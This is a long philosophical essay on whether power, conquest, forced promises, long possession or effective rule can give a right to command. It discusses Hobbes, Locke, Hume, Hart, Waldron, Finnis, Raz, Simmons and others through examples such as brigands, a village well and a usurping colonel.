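Burlamaqui had published a similar argument fifteen years earlier, in *Of the foundation of sovereignty, or the right of commanding*, a chapter of his *Principles of Natural Law* (1747). He was arguing against the doctrine of irresistible power in Hobbes's *De Cive*. Burlamaqui defined a right as what reason approves. He thought that we are obligated to obey someone only if our own reason would condemn us for resisting even when we could succeed.

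He asks us to imagine a being that has great power and means us harm. His argument has three steps:

1. Reason advises us to resist such a being and, if possible, to destroy it.
2. If we have a right to resist it, we have no obligation to obey it.
3. If we have no obligation to obey it, it has no right to command us.

Burlamaqui agrees that we should submit for a while when resistance would only make things worse, but he says that we would be "constrained, though not under an obligation", and would keep a full right to try every means of escape. A prisoner who behaves perfectly for ten years while loosening a bar in the window does not wrong a captor who holds him only by force when he escapes.

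In one sense, which Rousseau passes over quickly, the traveller in the wood *ought* to hand over his purse, because it isn't worth dying for. But this "ought" is advice about his own interests, like the Athenians' advice to the Melians, and it gives the brigand no claim-right to the purse.

Burlamaqui's third step is sound for claim-rights, but it would not rule out a bare liberty. On Byron's reading of *Leviathan*, a bare liberty is all that irresistible power gives God. To deny the malignant being even that liberty, Burlamaqui has to rely on his definition of a right as what reason approves, which a follower of Hobbes would reject.

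### A Creator who wanted his creatures to suffer

Jean Barbeyrac, who had translated the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf into French, had a more respectable theory. He thought that God may command us because God made us. He said that if a sculptor could bring his statues to life, he would be entitled to their obedience.

Burlamaqui replies by supposing that the Creator had made his creatures only to make them unhappy. He would still be their Creator, and he could still constrain them because they could not resist him, but Burlamaqui cannot conceive of any right or obligation between them.

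The case changes only the Creator's purpose. He still made everyone and has the same power, but the obligation disappears. If Burlamaqui is right about that, making people and overpowering them are not enough to give anyone a right to their obedience. A theologian who thinks that God's will is the only standard of right could insist that the wretched creatures ought to obey anyway. But Barbeyrac's theory is attractive largely because we assume that God is good, and Burlamaqui suspects that Barbeyrac assumed it too.

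Burlamaqui argues that a right to rule comes from "superiority of power, accompanied with wisdom and goodness". He reaches this view by elimination. A powerful being that took no interest in us would leave us as free as if it did not exist, and a malignant one would be our enemy. That leaves a being wise enough to know what would make us happy and good enough to want it. Goodness alone would not give it a right to rule, because we owe a benefactor gratitude, not obedience.

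He is less clear about what power contributes. He says that, properly speaking, wisdom and mildness would be enough to bind rational creatures, and that a ruler needs force only because people are careless or wicked. But in a footnote he insists that force is "a necessary part of the foundation of obligation". If so, people would have no obligation to a wise and good ruler who lost his army.

Burlamaqui's reason for obeying a good master, that obedience is the surest and shortest way to happiness, sounds like prudence again. He says that disobedient subjects who come to grief would have to blame themselves. A patient who ignores a wise and kind doctor may blame herself too, but the doctor still has no right to order her to take her medicine. Burlamaqui has shown that power alone is not sufficient for a right to rule, but it is much less clear that power combined with wisdom and goodness is.

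### What Pufendorf thought force adds

Burlamaqui believed that he mostly agreed with Pufendorf (1632–1694). In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), Pufendorf asked where the power to impose obligations comes from. A heading in the 1703 English translation gives the answer "Not from bare Strength", and the next heading also rules out mere excellence of nature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes Pufendorf's view that someone who imposes an obligation needs both the strength to threaten those who resist and "legitimate reasons" for demanding that they limit their freedom. The strength produces fear and the reasons produce respect. According to the encyclopedia, Pufendorf thought fear was needed to explain why an obligation is compelling, and respect to explain why it is legitimate.

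He mentions several reasons that could entitle a person to obedience. A ruler may have done his subjects some great service, or they may have willingly accepted his rule. The ruler may also wish them well, be able to provide for them better than they can for themselves, and actually claim to direct them. A man who can offer no reason except his power may frighten me into obeying, but once I stop being afraid, nothing prevents me from doing as I please.

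This difference rests on a distinction between physical and moral qualities. Behme (2009), in *Pufendorf and Universal Jurisprudence*, explains that for Pufendorf, physical qualities arise from the inner nature of things, while reasonable beings create obligations and rights by imposing rules on their own freedom. For example, appointing a customs officer gives him the right to open people's luggage but does not make him any stronger.

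Pufendorf also considers a ruler who has no power but gives people good reasons to obey him. They can ignore him with impunity until somebody stronger takes up his cause. But Pufendorf says these reasons make it their *duty* to obey, so they seem to have the duty before anyone can enforce it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that obligation requires both strength and reasons. It would be simpler to say that the reasons create the duty and that force makes people more likely to fulfill it.

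Leibniz raised a deeper difficulty for Pufendorf in 1706. If every obligation comes from a superior's command, and the superior must have just reasons for commanding, then justice must already matter before anyone has commanded anything. Pufendorf therefore needed some obligation that no superior had imposed.

### Hart's gunman

Hart used a gunman instead of the brigand and left out the theology. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued against the English jurist John Austin (1790–1859), who had explained laws as a sovereign's orders, backed by threats. On Austin's theory, a state differs from a gunman mainly in that people habitually obey it and its orders are general.

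A gunman orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. If the man hands it over, we say he "was obliged" to. Hart observes that it would be a mistake to say he "had an obligation" to.

The first statement is mostly about psychology. The man believed that he would be harmed if he kept his money, and he gave it up to avoid the harm. Hart adds that the harm must be serious compared with losing the money, so a threat to pinch him would not count, and that the man must have reasonable grounds for believing the threat. The statement also normally implies that he did hand over the money.

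None of this applies to having an obligation. A conscript who hides in a barn for a whole war still has an obligation to report for service, even if he is sure that nobody will find him. The gunman's victim was obliged without having an obligation, so facts about fear are not enough to give someone an obligation. They are not necessary either, since the conscript has an obligation without being obliged.

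Hart thinks the gunman's order creates no obligation because no social rule backs it. To say that someone has an obligation is to apply an accepted rule to his case. Rules of grammar and etiquette don't create obligations, since nobody has an obligation to say "you were" instead of "you was". Hart says people speak of obligations when they press hard for everyone to follow a rule, usually because they think it is necessary to social life or to some part of it they prize. They also recognise that following the rule may mean giving up something they want.

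This explains why a fighter can gain a title by winning in the ring but not by attacking someone in a corridor. But a rule that people accept may still be a bad one. *Hart's positivism*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that Hart describes what happens when the members of a society *think* they have an obligation, and that people are often mistaken about their obligations. If the band at the well trained the villagers' children to scold anyone outside the band who drank, there would be a rule of obligation in Hart's sense, but a thirsty villager might do no wrong by breaking it.

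### Is obligation only fear of punishment?

A defender of power could object that Rousseau and Hart made their case easier by choosing criminals as examples. A tax office feels different from a brigand, but perhaps the only difference is that it makes its threats regularly, politely and in writing. On this view, all obligation is ultimately fear of sanctions, which we stop noticing when the threats are familiar enough. Replying that an obligation, by definition, holds even when one could escape punishment does not settle the matter, because the sanction theorist can say that nothing fits the definition.

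Austin held that to have an obligation is to be likely to suffer for disobeying, and Holmes's account of legal duty was much the same. Hart objected that, if they were right, it would be a contradiction to say that a man had an obligation to report for service but had bribed the police so well that he was in no danger of punishment. People often say such things without contradicting themselves.

The theorist might answer that obligation depends on whether people *usually* suffer for that kind of disobedience. Hart partly agrees, since he thinks there would be little point in talking about legal obligations if they were not generally enforced. But the amended theory still implies that threats like the gunman's can create obligations. Suppose that in one town a gang smashes the windows of 95 out of every 100 shopkeepers who refuse to pay for "protection", while the authorities punish 30 out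 of every 100 tax evaders. If obligation is the likelihood of suffering for disobedience, the shopkeepers have a much stronger obligation to pay the gang than to pay their taxes.

Hart's main objection is that people who have a rule treat a breach of it as a *reason* for punishment, not merely as a sign that punishment will follow. A shopkeeper who misses a payment to a gang can expect a broken window, but she has done nothing to justify one.

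A more resourceful theorist will count other people's anger and one's own conscience as sanctions. Parents scold a girl for stealing, and she grows up to feel uneasy about theft even when she is alone. Guilt would then be a fear that remains after the danger has gone, like the unease of a man who still avoids a house where a fierce dog used to live. This is a good account of how people may come to feel guilty, and some of it is probably true.

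Suppose a man cheated his sister out of her half of their parents' house. She has died and nobody else knows, but he feels guilty. If guilt were just leftover fear, he ought to want a cure for it, just as a man who is afraid of a house would be glad to lose his fear once he knows that its dog is gone. Instead, he may decide that he has good reason to feel guilty, and give the money to his sister's children. A theorist who thinks guilt is leftover fear can say that he is only buying relief. But a pill would cost less, and he might well refuse it because he is thinking about what he did to her rather than worrying about what will happen to him.

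People without a conscience pose the opposite problem for this theory. Hart mentions a hardened swindler who leaves without paying his rent and feels no pressure to pay. If nobody catches him, he suffers no sanction of any kind, so on this theory he had no obligation, although a nervous tenant across the landing who felt that pressure did. People could then rid themselves of obligations by becoming callous. When the landlady complains that the swindler got away with it, she means that he owed her the money and escaped. Counting her anger as his punishment would not solve the problem, because he may never hear of it, and she is angry because he owed her the rent, so her anger cannot be what made him owe it.

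The English philosopher John Stuart Mill also linked wrongdoing to punishment by law, opinion or conscience, but in a way that avoids these problems. In a passage quoted by Darwall (2007) in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Mill says that calling an action wrong implies that the person *ought* to suffer one of these punishments, not that he will. Darwall also quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, for whom an action is wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. The swindler did wrong on both accounts, since he deserved a punishment that he never received.

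The best form of the sanction theory ties obligation to having reason to feel guilty, so it no longer derives obligation from power. A traveller who manages to keep his purse from a brigand may have good reason to be afraid, but no reason to feel guilty, even if the brigand comes back with a bigger gun.

Darwall gives the example of someone standing on your foot. You might get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, or you might demand that he get off. When you demand it, you assume that you have the authority to do so and that he will have to answer to you if he ignores you. A brigand can make demands, but he has no such authority. Darwall says that we do not respect the law in the way a fighter respects his opponent's left jab. He also argues that premises which leave out this kind of authority can never entail a conclusion that includes it. If he is right, threats alone cannot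 create an obligation, however many there are.

He admits that a sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that anyone has such authority. A sanction theorist could fall back on that position and say that people believe in obligations but there is really only fear. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help the baron. If there are no obligations, the carter has no obligation to pay the toll, and the baron will have to keep his soldiers on the bridge all night to collect it.

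## Submission to a conqueror as a source of duty

The baron could also make the carter promise to pay the toll. Suppose his soldiers catch her crossing without paying, and he spares her life in exchange for her oath to pay from then on. If her promise is valid, she owes the toll even on nights when nobody guards the bridge. Her duty would come from her own promise, and force would have produced it only indirectly, by frightening her into promising.

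### Hobbes on promises made from fear

In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes a "commonwealth by acquisition", a state founded by force. To escape death, the defeated promise to obey the victor for as long as he leaves them their lives and the freedom of their bodies. Hobbes insists that the victor's right to rule comes from this promise and not from his victory. Byron points out that Hobbes's human sovereigns, unlike God, gain a right to rule only when people voluntarily transfer it to them.

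Hobbes distinguishes a captive in chains, who has promised nothing, from a servant, who has given his word and whose master trusts him to walk about freely. The captive may justly break out and kill his captor, but the servant does wrong if he runs away. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, which closes *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man in prison or chains is "not Conquered, though Overcome".

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a promise made under threat of violence can be binding. A prisoner of war whose captors trust him to pay a ransom must pay it. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Even a man who promises money to a thief must pay, until the law of his country releases him. Hobbes reasons that the man could lawfully have given the thief the money, so he could lawfully promise it, and "what I lawfully Covenant,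 I cannot lawfully break".

Hobbes does not think that fear makes an action involuntary. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he gives the example of a man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid that his ship will sink. The man acts willingly, since he could have kept the goods and risked sinking.

Hobbes's most ambitious argument is that every government rests on fear. People who set up a sovereign by agreement do so because they fear one another, and people who submit to a conqueror do so because they fear him. If fear made promises void, he concludes, nobody in any kind of state would have a duty to obey.

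Whether a promise made from fear is binding depends partly on where the danger comes from. If a drowning man promises a passing boatman ten pounds for a rescue, he acts from fear but probably still owes the money. If the boatman pushed him in, the man owes nothing. So a promise extorted by a wrongful threat can be void even if other promises made from fear are binding.

Hobbes would answer that the conqueror's threat was not wrongful. In the state of nature the conqueror is at liberty to kill his enemies, so he does not owe it to them to spare their lives and may demand obedience in return for doing so. This is a good answer if Hobbes is right that nobody has a claim-right to life before there is a government. If people do have that right, the conqueror is demanding obedience in return for something he already owes them.

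There is also a practical case for honouring some forced promises. If a prisoner's promise of ransom were never binding, captors would have less reason to take prisoners alive, and a defeated prince could not secure peace by treaty. This is a good reason to pay a ransom, but a much weaker reason to obey a conqueror for life.

Hobbes also uses the idea of a promise very loosely. He says anyone who lives openly under a conqueror's protection has tacitly promised to obey him. He even explains a child's duty to obey its mother this way, since everyone is "supposed to promise obedience" to a person who can save or destroy them. But a newborn cannot promise anything. If the mother's power over the child is enough for us to assume a promise, then the promise is a fiction and her right comes from her power.

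### Locke on robbers and conquerors

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) devoted a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) to conquest. He imagines that a robber breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal a deed handing over his estate. Locke argues that the deed gives the robber no title, and that an unjust conqueror likewise gains no title by his sword. A crown and a large number of followers do not excuse the crime, though they may make it worse. In practice, he says, great robbers punish little ones but enjoy "laurels and triumphs" themselves, because nobody is strong enough to punish them.

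A conqueror might say that the people he defeated have consented to his rule. Locke replies that the conqueror thereby admits he needs their consent, and that an extorted promise is not consent. If a man takes a farmer's horse by force, he ought to return it at once, and the farmer may retake it. Likewise, a man who forces a promise from the farmer ought to release him from it, and if he doesn't, the farmer may decide for himself whether to keep it. The promise doesn't bind the farmer just because he spoke the words, since a man who hands his purse to a robber has still been robbed.

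Locke and Hobbes agree that victory alone gives no right to rule. They disagree about whether the victor had done wrong before asking the defeated to promise obedience. Locke thinks that a law of nature forbids people to attack one another even where there is no government, and that this law cannot bind a victim to a promise that the attacker got by breaking the law. Anyone who thinks murder would be wrong without a government should side with Locke.

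Locke also considers a conqueror who was in the right because the other side started an unjust war. This conqueror gains absolute power over the lives of those who took part in the aggression. Locke thinks they forfeited their lives by using unjust force, so even this harsh right comes from what they did and not from the victor's strength. They would have forfeited their lives even if they had won, though nobody could have punished them.

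Locke argues that a conqueror gains no power over people who took no part in the war. He does not blame a whole nation for its rulers' unjust war, because the people had no right to wage such a war and so could not have given that right to their rulers. A father also has no power over his child's life or liberty, so he cannot forfeit them by fighting, and the conqueror's absolute power ends when the men he defeated die. Hobbes, by contrast, holds that a master may use his servant's children as he sees fit.

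The same reasoning protects most of the land. A just conqueror may take compensation for his losses and the cost of the war, but an aggressor's wife owns a share of the family's property and his children have a right to support from it. Locke says that if there is not enough for everyone, a conqueror with plenty to spare must take less so that the children do not starve. Compensation would rarely equal the value of a country's land. An invading army usually destroys a year or two of crops, and Locke thinks even five years' produce is worth far less than owning the land for ever. He makes an exception where there is more land than the inhabitants use, and lets anyone take what lies waste. This exception favoured English colonists in America, who often called land waste when its inhabitants hunted on it.

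Locke concludes that when a conqueror has forced a government on people, their descendants may throw it off whenever they get the chance, unless they have freely consented to it. He gives the example of the Greek Christians, most of whom lived in lands the Turks had ruled for more than two centuries.

### Hume on the original contract

If free consent is necessary, hardly any government has a right to obedience. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), wrote that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. A bold man with an army can rule a people a hundred times as numerous as his supporters, because he gives his enemies no chance to meet and learn how many they are. Even the soldiers who keep him in power may want him gone without knowing that their comrades want it too.

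The famous examples of popular consent did not impress Hume either. He says that a majority of seven hundred men decided the Revolution of 1688–89, which put William III on the English throne, for nearly ten million people. He adds that in democratic Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey a law had voted for it.

Defenders of consent theory often say that people tacitly agree to a government by staying in the country. Hume compares this to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though somebody carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has little more choice about staying. Hume's argument is also a good reply to Hobbes's claim that people promise obedience by living openly under a conqueror's protection.

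Hume adds the case of a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years over people who secretly hate him. When an army restores their old king, they are overjoyed. They lived as quietly under the usurper as they do under the king, so if living quietly in a country counts as consent, they consented to both.

Locke could accept all this and reply that most governments have no right to rule. Hume therefore needs a different account of why people should obey. If someone says that we must obey because we promised to, Hume asks why we must keep promises. His answer is that people could not trade or rely on each other if nobody had to keep promises. But they could not live together without government either, so the same kind of reason supports obedience directly, without any appeal to a promise.

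This argument is better at showing that people need some government than at showing which one they should obey. A promise is made to a particular person, so it is clear who is owed the duty. But a farmer can't work out from the general usefulness of government whether to pay his taxes to the king or to the king's rival across the river. Hume decides between rulers mainly by who has held power. People obey a new conqueror out of fear and feel no obligation to him. Over time they come to see his family as their rightful rulers, and then they consent *because* they think long possession has given him a right to rule. Hume thinks they are largely right. He calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but where it doesn't, he gives considerable weight to the claim of whoever is already in power, because revolutions do so much harm.

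### Whether time can cure a bad title

Private owners' titles would also be in doubt if long possession counted for nothing. Hume says that if we traced the ownership of any land or house back far enough, we would find fraud or injustice somewhere. Many legal systems therefore allow prescription, by which someone who has held a thing for long enough can become its owner.

In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says that arguments for prescription usually rest on what happens as the years pass, rather than on the passage of time itself. Evidence disappears, so courts can no longer tell who owned what. An owner who never objects may seem to have given up the claim. The new holders grow attached to the place, plan their lives around it and leave it to children who took nothing from anyone. *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction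 to a collection of papers, reports Daniel Loewe's view that the legitimate expectations of today's citizens should take precedence over historical claims to territory.

But a conqueror can bring about many of these things himself, by burning the land records or frightening the owners so badly that they never object. English law guards against this for rights of way. Someone who claims a right to cross a field because he has done so for decades must have done it without force, secrecy or permission, a condition few conquerors could meet.

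The heirs' innocence is a better argument, but it doesn't make them owners. A woman who inherits a stolen painting is also innocent, and she may still have to return it. An heir who lost the only home she had ever known would suffer a much greater hardship, and a court could reasonably take that into account.

### Waldron's waterholes

Waldron makes a more ambitious argument, based mainly on need. In his example, several groups live on a plain, and each has fairly acquired a waterhole. While there is plenty of water, each may keep the others away from its own. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except group G's, and G may no longer turn away its thirsty neighbours in group F.

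Suppose that F, out of greed, had already forced its way to G's waterhole before the drought. That was unjust, but once the drought comes, F is entitled to share the water, just as it would have been if it had stayed at home. Waldron says that the change in circumstances has superseded the injustice. He means that F's use of the water is no longer wrong, not just that it is too late to put things right. F may still owe compensation for the invasion.

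In another version, the invaders have stranded themselves. They could have reached a working waterhole in the west from their old home, but it is too far from G's. Even if we feel that the invaders deserve no help, Waldron asks us to consider their infant children, many of whom would die on the journey. The children are there only because of their parents' crime, in which they had no part.

Waldron first developed the argument for New Zealand, where his own ancestors were settlers. The British Crown bought most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron doesn't defend the purchase. But New Zealand now has about twenty times as many people as in 1840, and the settlers' millions of descendants have no other country that would take them all. He contrasts them with Israeli settlers in the Occupied Territories.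 He considers those settlements unjustly founded and says their residents can return to Israel, which is less than a day's walk away.

Patton replies in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that unjust holdings may become just under limited conditions. Patton adds that it is not clear that the colonisation of Australia meets them.

Waldron denies that his argument is a surrender to power. The invaders' children have a claim because they are thirsty, and they would have the same claim if they had wandered to the waterhole by accident. But he admits the distressing consequence that if an army drives out a whole population that has no real prospect of returning, the result may have to be accepted as a matter of justice. The Athenian colonists on Melos might then have gained a right to stay because Athens had removed the population so thoroughly.

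### Rewarding those who hold on

Critics object that this gives invaders a reason to hold on to what they seize. If F can keep G from recovering the waterhole until children are living beside it, F will get to stay.

Waldron answers that an injustice should be stopped or reversed at once, and that the chance of its becoming acceptable later makes this more urgent, if anything. He also says that denying people what they are now justly entitled to, in order to deter future invaders, would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals.

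Waldron's argument is convincing about thirsty children, but less so about attachment. He thinks new holders can also gain a right to a place partly because they have grown attached to it while the old owners have built lives elsewhere. But the old owners had to build lives elsewhere because the invaders kept them out, so force produced the fact that counts in the invaders' favour.

The comparison with the innocent man also assumes that we already know what justice gives each side. In a footnote, Waldron says his reply depends on treating the demands of justice as uncompromising, rather than as something we might adjust to get a better system overall. Someone who agrees with Hume that rules of property exist because they are useful will want to know what a rule encourages people to do before accepting it as just.

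Making the invaders pay reparations would reduce their reward. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that changed circumstances may cancel a claim to get the land back without cancelling a claim to reparation. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, illustrates the difference with a thief who destroys the bicycle he stole. He can't return it, but he still owes the owner something, such as money and an apology. Lambrecht thinks Harrison is wrong to base claims to reparation on the harm an injustice caused, and would base them on the injustice itself. People born generations later can't easily say the injustice left them worse off, because without it their ancestors would have led different lives and they would probably never have been born.

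### The well after fifty years

The band at the village well has a poor case for prescription, which is the gaining of a right through long possession. It still posts guards, so it has never stopped using force. Everybody remembers whose well it was, and the villagers' failure to take it back shows only that they were afraid. The band's grandchildren are attached to the place, which is a good reason not to drive them from their homes, but it doesn't justify keeping the villagers from the water.

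Waldron's argument helps the grandchildren more if they have no other water. Their need supersedes nothing if there is a good spring an hour's walk away. If the well is the only water for days around, they have a claim-right to drink from it, and the villagers would wrong them by shutting them out. But the villagers need water too, so the grandchildren gain a share of it, not the exclusive title the band wanted. In Waldron's story, even the rightful owners lost their right to exclude others during the drought, so the invaders could hardly have gained that right from it. A villager who crept past the guards at night and took only her own share would not wrong the grandchildren.

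The band's position would not improve much if the village elders had sworn at spearpoint that nobody from the village would ever drink there again. Hobbes would hold the elders to their oath if the band had then let them go free, but not if they were dying of thirst, because he thinks nobody can give up the right to preserve his own life. Locke would say the oath never bound them and certainly could not bind their grandchildren.

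Most of the raiders benefited from the raid by drinking from the well for the rest of their lives, and no settlement today can undo that benefit. But a girl who was ten at the time of the raid is sixty now. She can demand reparation for her own loss, and because she was born before the raid, nobody can object that she would not exist without it.

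## Effective rule as a condition of authority

A moderate view of power holds that legitimate authority, a moral right to rule, requires power, but that power alone never gives anyone that right. The view starts from cases like the following. The band at the well has no right to keep the water to itself, but suppose that in a dry month only its guards can stop everyone from draining the well in a day. A villager might then have a good reason to wait her turn when the guards tell her to.

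### After an earthquake

An earthquake brings down a block of flats. People run out and start digging, but they throw rubble where others are working, park across the road the ambulances need, and make so much noise that nobody can hear the people underneath. A surveyor, a nurse and a bus driver could each direct the rescue. The bus driver climbs onto a van and shouts orders, and people obey.

Two more crews arrive with tools. Each has to choose between the bus driver's plan and the surveyor's, which is slightly better. If both crews follow the surveyor, they will save twelve people, and if both follow the driver, they will save ten. If they split up, they will get in each other's way and save only four. A crew leader who expects the other crew to follow the driver should follow her too, even if he knows the surveyor has the better plan. If he is unsure what the other crew will do, he should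 follow her if he thinks the chance that it will follow her is above four in seven, or about 57 percent.

So the driver's de facto power, the fact that people generally obey her orders, gives others a reason to follow her even though she has no soldiers. Even a crew that could safely ignore her has this reason, whereas the baron's soldiers on the bridge gave no reason to anyone who could safely ignore them.

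This reason depends on several other facts about the rescue. If the crews were only looking for somebody's coin collection, they could go home. If two blocks had collapsed in different streets, the crews would not need a single plan. The driver must also be reasonably good at the job. If her plan would save only three people, a crew leader would do better to break away, since the crews would save four even if they split up. If she sent everyone to dig out a jeweller's safe, nobody would have a reason to obey.

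A loud voice may be enough to lead people for one night if nearly all of them want the same thing. Over months, some people will cheat, and the others will stop cooperating if they think the cheats are getting away with it. Force therefore has a respectable but limited purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that legitimate authority requires the power to compel unwilling people, partly to assure willing people that the others will comply too.

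### Anscombe and the necessary task

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) asked how a government differs from a gang, since both give orders and hurt people who disobey. In *On the Source of the Authority of the State* (1978), she compared governments with parents. Somebody has to bring up a child, and nobody can do it unless the child generally obeys. Anscombe held that people who have a task necessary to human life have a right to what they need to do it. Parents therefore have a right to some obedience. This right comes from neither the child's consent nor the parents' greater strength. A government's task of protecting people from violence and doing justice between them also requires obedience.

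In *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, Nieswandt (2016) explains that for Anscombe, human nature often determines what is good for people, but the duties that come from other people's rights depend on social practices. So people everywhere may need protection from thieves, but who is allowed to arrest a thief varies from place to place.

On Anscombe's account, authority requires the power to do the job it exists to do. A father who has moved to another continent can hardly claim a right to be obeyed at bedtime. The job must also be necessary, and the right to be obeyed covers only what the job requires. A father has the right to tell his son to come in from the road, but not to steal cigarettes for him.

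It is harder to determine whose job it is to protect people. Christmas, in *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, quotes Anscombe's remark that in a place "rather smoothly run by the Mafia" she might feel as safe as people do under many governments. Parents usually acquire their task by having a child, while a Mafia boss may have acquired his by shooting the police chief. If he now protects the town, the task is as necessary as before, but its necessity does not show that the task is his.

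### Finnis and the fact of being followed

The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis gives a blunt answer, which is that the job belongs, at least to begin with, to whoever can actually do it. His argument in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) goes roughly like this:

1. A community has many problems that its members can solve only by acting on one plan, and usually several plans would be reasonable.
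2. They can settle on a plan only by agreeing unanimously or by treating somebody's decision as authoritative.
3. A large community will hardly ever agree unanimously.
4. The common good therefore requires authority.
5. If people will generally act on one person's decisions, and on nobody else's, that person can provide what the common good requires.
6. That person therefore has authority, unless something defeats the presumption.

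Finnis argues that clever and dedicated people may need someone in charge more than selfish or stupid people do, because they keep thinking of new and better plans. The surveyor was trying to help, but a street full of people doing the same would have been chaotic.

The fact that people follow someone supports the conclusion only when combined with the moral claim that the common good requires authority, so the argument does not derive an "ought" from an "is".

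Finnis also rejects the idea that authority has to begin with the people and pass from them to a ruler. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine (1542–1621) reasoned that since government is necessary, but no particular person is entitled by nature to govern, the right to govern must belong to the whole people. Finnis accepts both premises but points out that the conclusion does not follow. A ship needs a captain and nobody is born its captain, but it does not follow that the passengers are jointly its captain.

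On this view, it does not matter much why people comply, whether from fear, hope for favours, or belief that God chose the ruler. Finnis cites the fifteenth-century English judge Sir John Fortescue, who thought that nearly all kingdoms began in usurpation, but that natural law could establish a government through wicked people as well as good ones.

Finnis adds two limits. A ruler who uses his position for thoroughly unreasonable ends may lose his claim to authority. And where a constitution already specifies who should rule, people should normally support only that person. The second limit matters most in the first hours of a coup, when officers and civil servants are still deciding whom to obey. If they all wait to see who wins, whoever looks most likely to win will take power.

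### Raz and better reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) returned to the service conception, a theory he had presented twenty years earlier in *The Morality of Freedom*. He gave it that name because authorities are supposed to serve the people they direct. Someone has legitimate authority over a man if he would act better on the reasons he already has by following her directives than by deciding for himself. Raz added that the matter must be one in which acting on the right reasons is more important than making one's own decision. A matchmaker might find a woman a better husband than she would find for herself, but that would not give the matchmaker authority to marry her off.

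Raz thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not just add one more reason. Suppose the bus driver picks the right place to dig eight times out of ten, and one of the diggers picks it six times out of ten. If the digger ignores the driver whenever he disagrees with her, he will always dig where he would have dug anyway, and he will be right only six times out of ten. To benefit from her better judgement, he has to follow her even when he thinks she is mistaken.

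Some kinds of authority that Raz describes do not depend on power. A doctor can be an authority on a patient's heart even if all her other patients ignore her. But much of a government's usefulness comes from getting people to act together, and nobody can drive more safely by following a traffic rule that everyone else ignores. Raz therefore saw a strong case that a *political* authority must have de facto power to be legitimate. Even then, it has authority only where people do better by following it. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to her government about the safety of drugs, although her neighbours do.

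This is more precise than Finnis's argument, but it doesn't show that someone with a good reason to follow a person owes her obedience. Darwall, who argued that premises about threats never establish authority, has a similar objection here. A man might manage his savings better if he did whatever a financial expert told him. If he ignores her advice, he is being foolish, but he does not wrong her, and she has no standing to demand that he buy bonds.

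### A usurper who keeps order

These theories are easy to accept when the person in charge is a well-meaning bus driver. Suppose instead that a colonel overthrows an elected president during a drought. He arrests her ministers, and she escapes abroad. He governs well. The courts reopen within a week, the hospitals have electricity, and he limits each household to 200 litres of water a day, just enough to make the reservoir last until the rains. The question here is what his subjects morally owe him, which is separate from whether judges should recognise his decrees as law.

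Suppose a woman could draw 400 litres without anyone noticing. If she does, her neighbours further along the pipe will have less, and if many people do the same, the reservoir will run dry. Hume would have told her to obey because society needs government. All three later theories also give her a strong reason to keep to 200 litres. A different limit might have been fairer, but everyone else is observing this one.

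But when she cheats, she wrongs her neighbours, and it is much less clear that she also wrongs the colonel. Suppose he also orders every household to hang his portrait in the window. Nothing useful depends on this order, and if she puts the portrait in a drawer, nobody has grounds for complaint. If the colonel had a general claim-right to her obedience, she would wrong him by doing so. Or suppose a general overthrows the colonel and keeps the water limit. Her duty to observe it continues without a break, which would be surprising if she had owed it to the colonel.

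The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a duty not to interfere with an authority from a duty to obey it. Foreign governments, for example, should not interfere with a legitimate state, but they need not obey its laws. The woman's duty goes beyond not wrecking the order the colonel has created. To treat her neighbours fairly, she has to do exactly what he ordered, down to the number of litres. So she ought to comply with the order, but she owes this to her neighbours and not to him. Finnis's own view is close to this. He says that, strictly speaking, a ruler has no right to be obeyed, although a ruler can make laws that people are morally obliged to follow.

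The colonel arrested everyone else who knew how to run the reservoir, so even if there would be no water without him, that does not prove his right to rule. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a warehouse and is the only person there who knows where the hydrants are. People should follow his directions until the fire is out, but it would be absurd for him to claim afterwards that their cooperation proves his right to command them.

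The duty to keep the water flowing also does not give the colonel a right to stay in office. Army clerks would not wrong their neighbours by striking if a two-day strike would bring him down and leave the pumps running, but they probably would if the strike would stop the pumps for a month.

### Simmons's objection

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, A. John Simmons (1999) argues that many philosophers confuse two questions about states. The question of justification is whether it is good to have a state of a certain kind. The question of legitimacy is whether a state has a right to rule *you*, meaning an exclusive right to impose duties on you, to have you obey, and to use force if you don't.

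Simmons compares states with businesses. An insurance company cannot sign you up without asking and then send you a bill, even if it is efficient and charitable, offers excellent policies, and makes the world better by existing. Simmons grants that states do far more important things, such as suppressing violence and solving coordination problems. But he thinks that people are naturally free, so no institution acquires a right over them merely by being useful. It must have dealt with each person in a way that creates that right, above all by obtaining their free consent.

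Simmons argues that if everyone has a duty to support justice, and therefore to support just states, that duty applies to all just states equally. It would not require a Dane to pay taxes to Denmark instead of sending the money to some needier just state. Living within a state's borders does not determine which state a person must support either, since a just state may largely ignore people in a remote valley or a dangerous part of a city.

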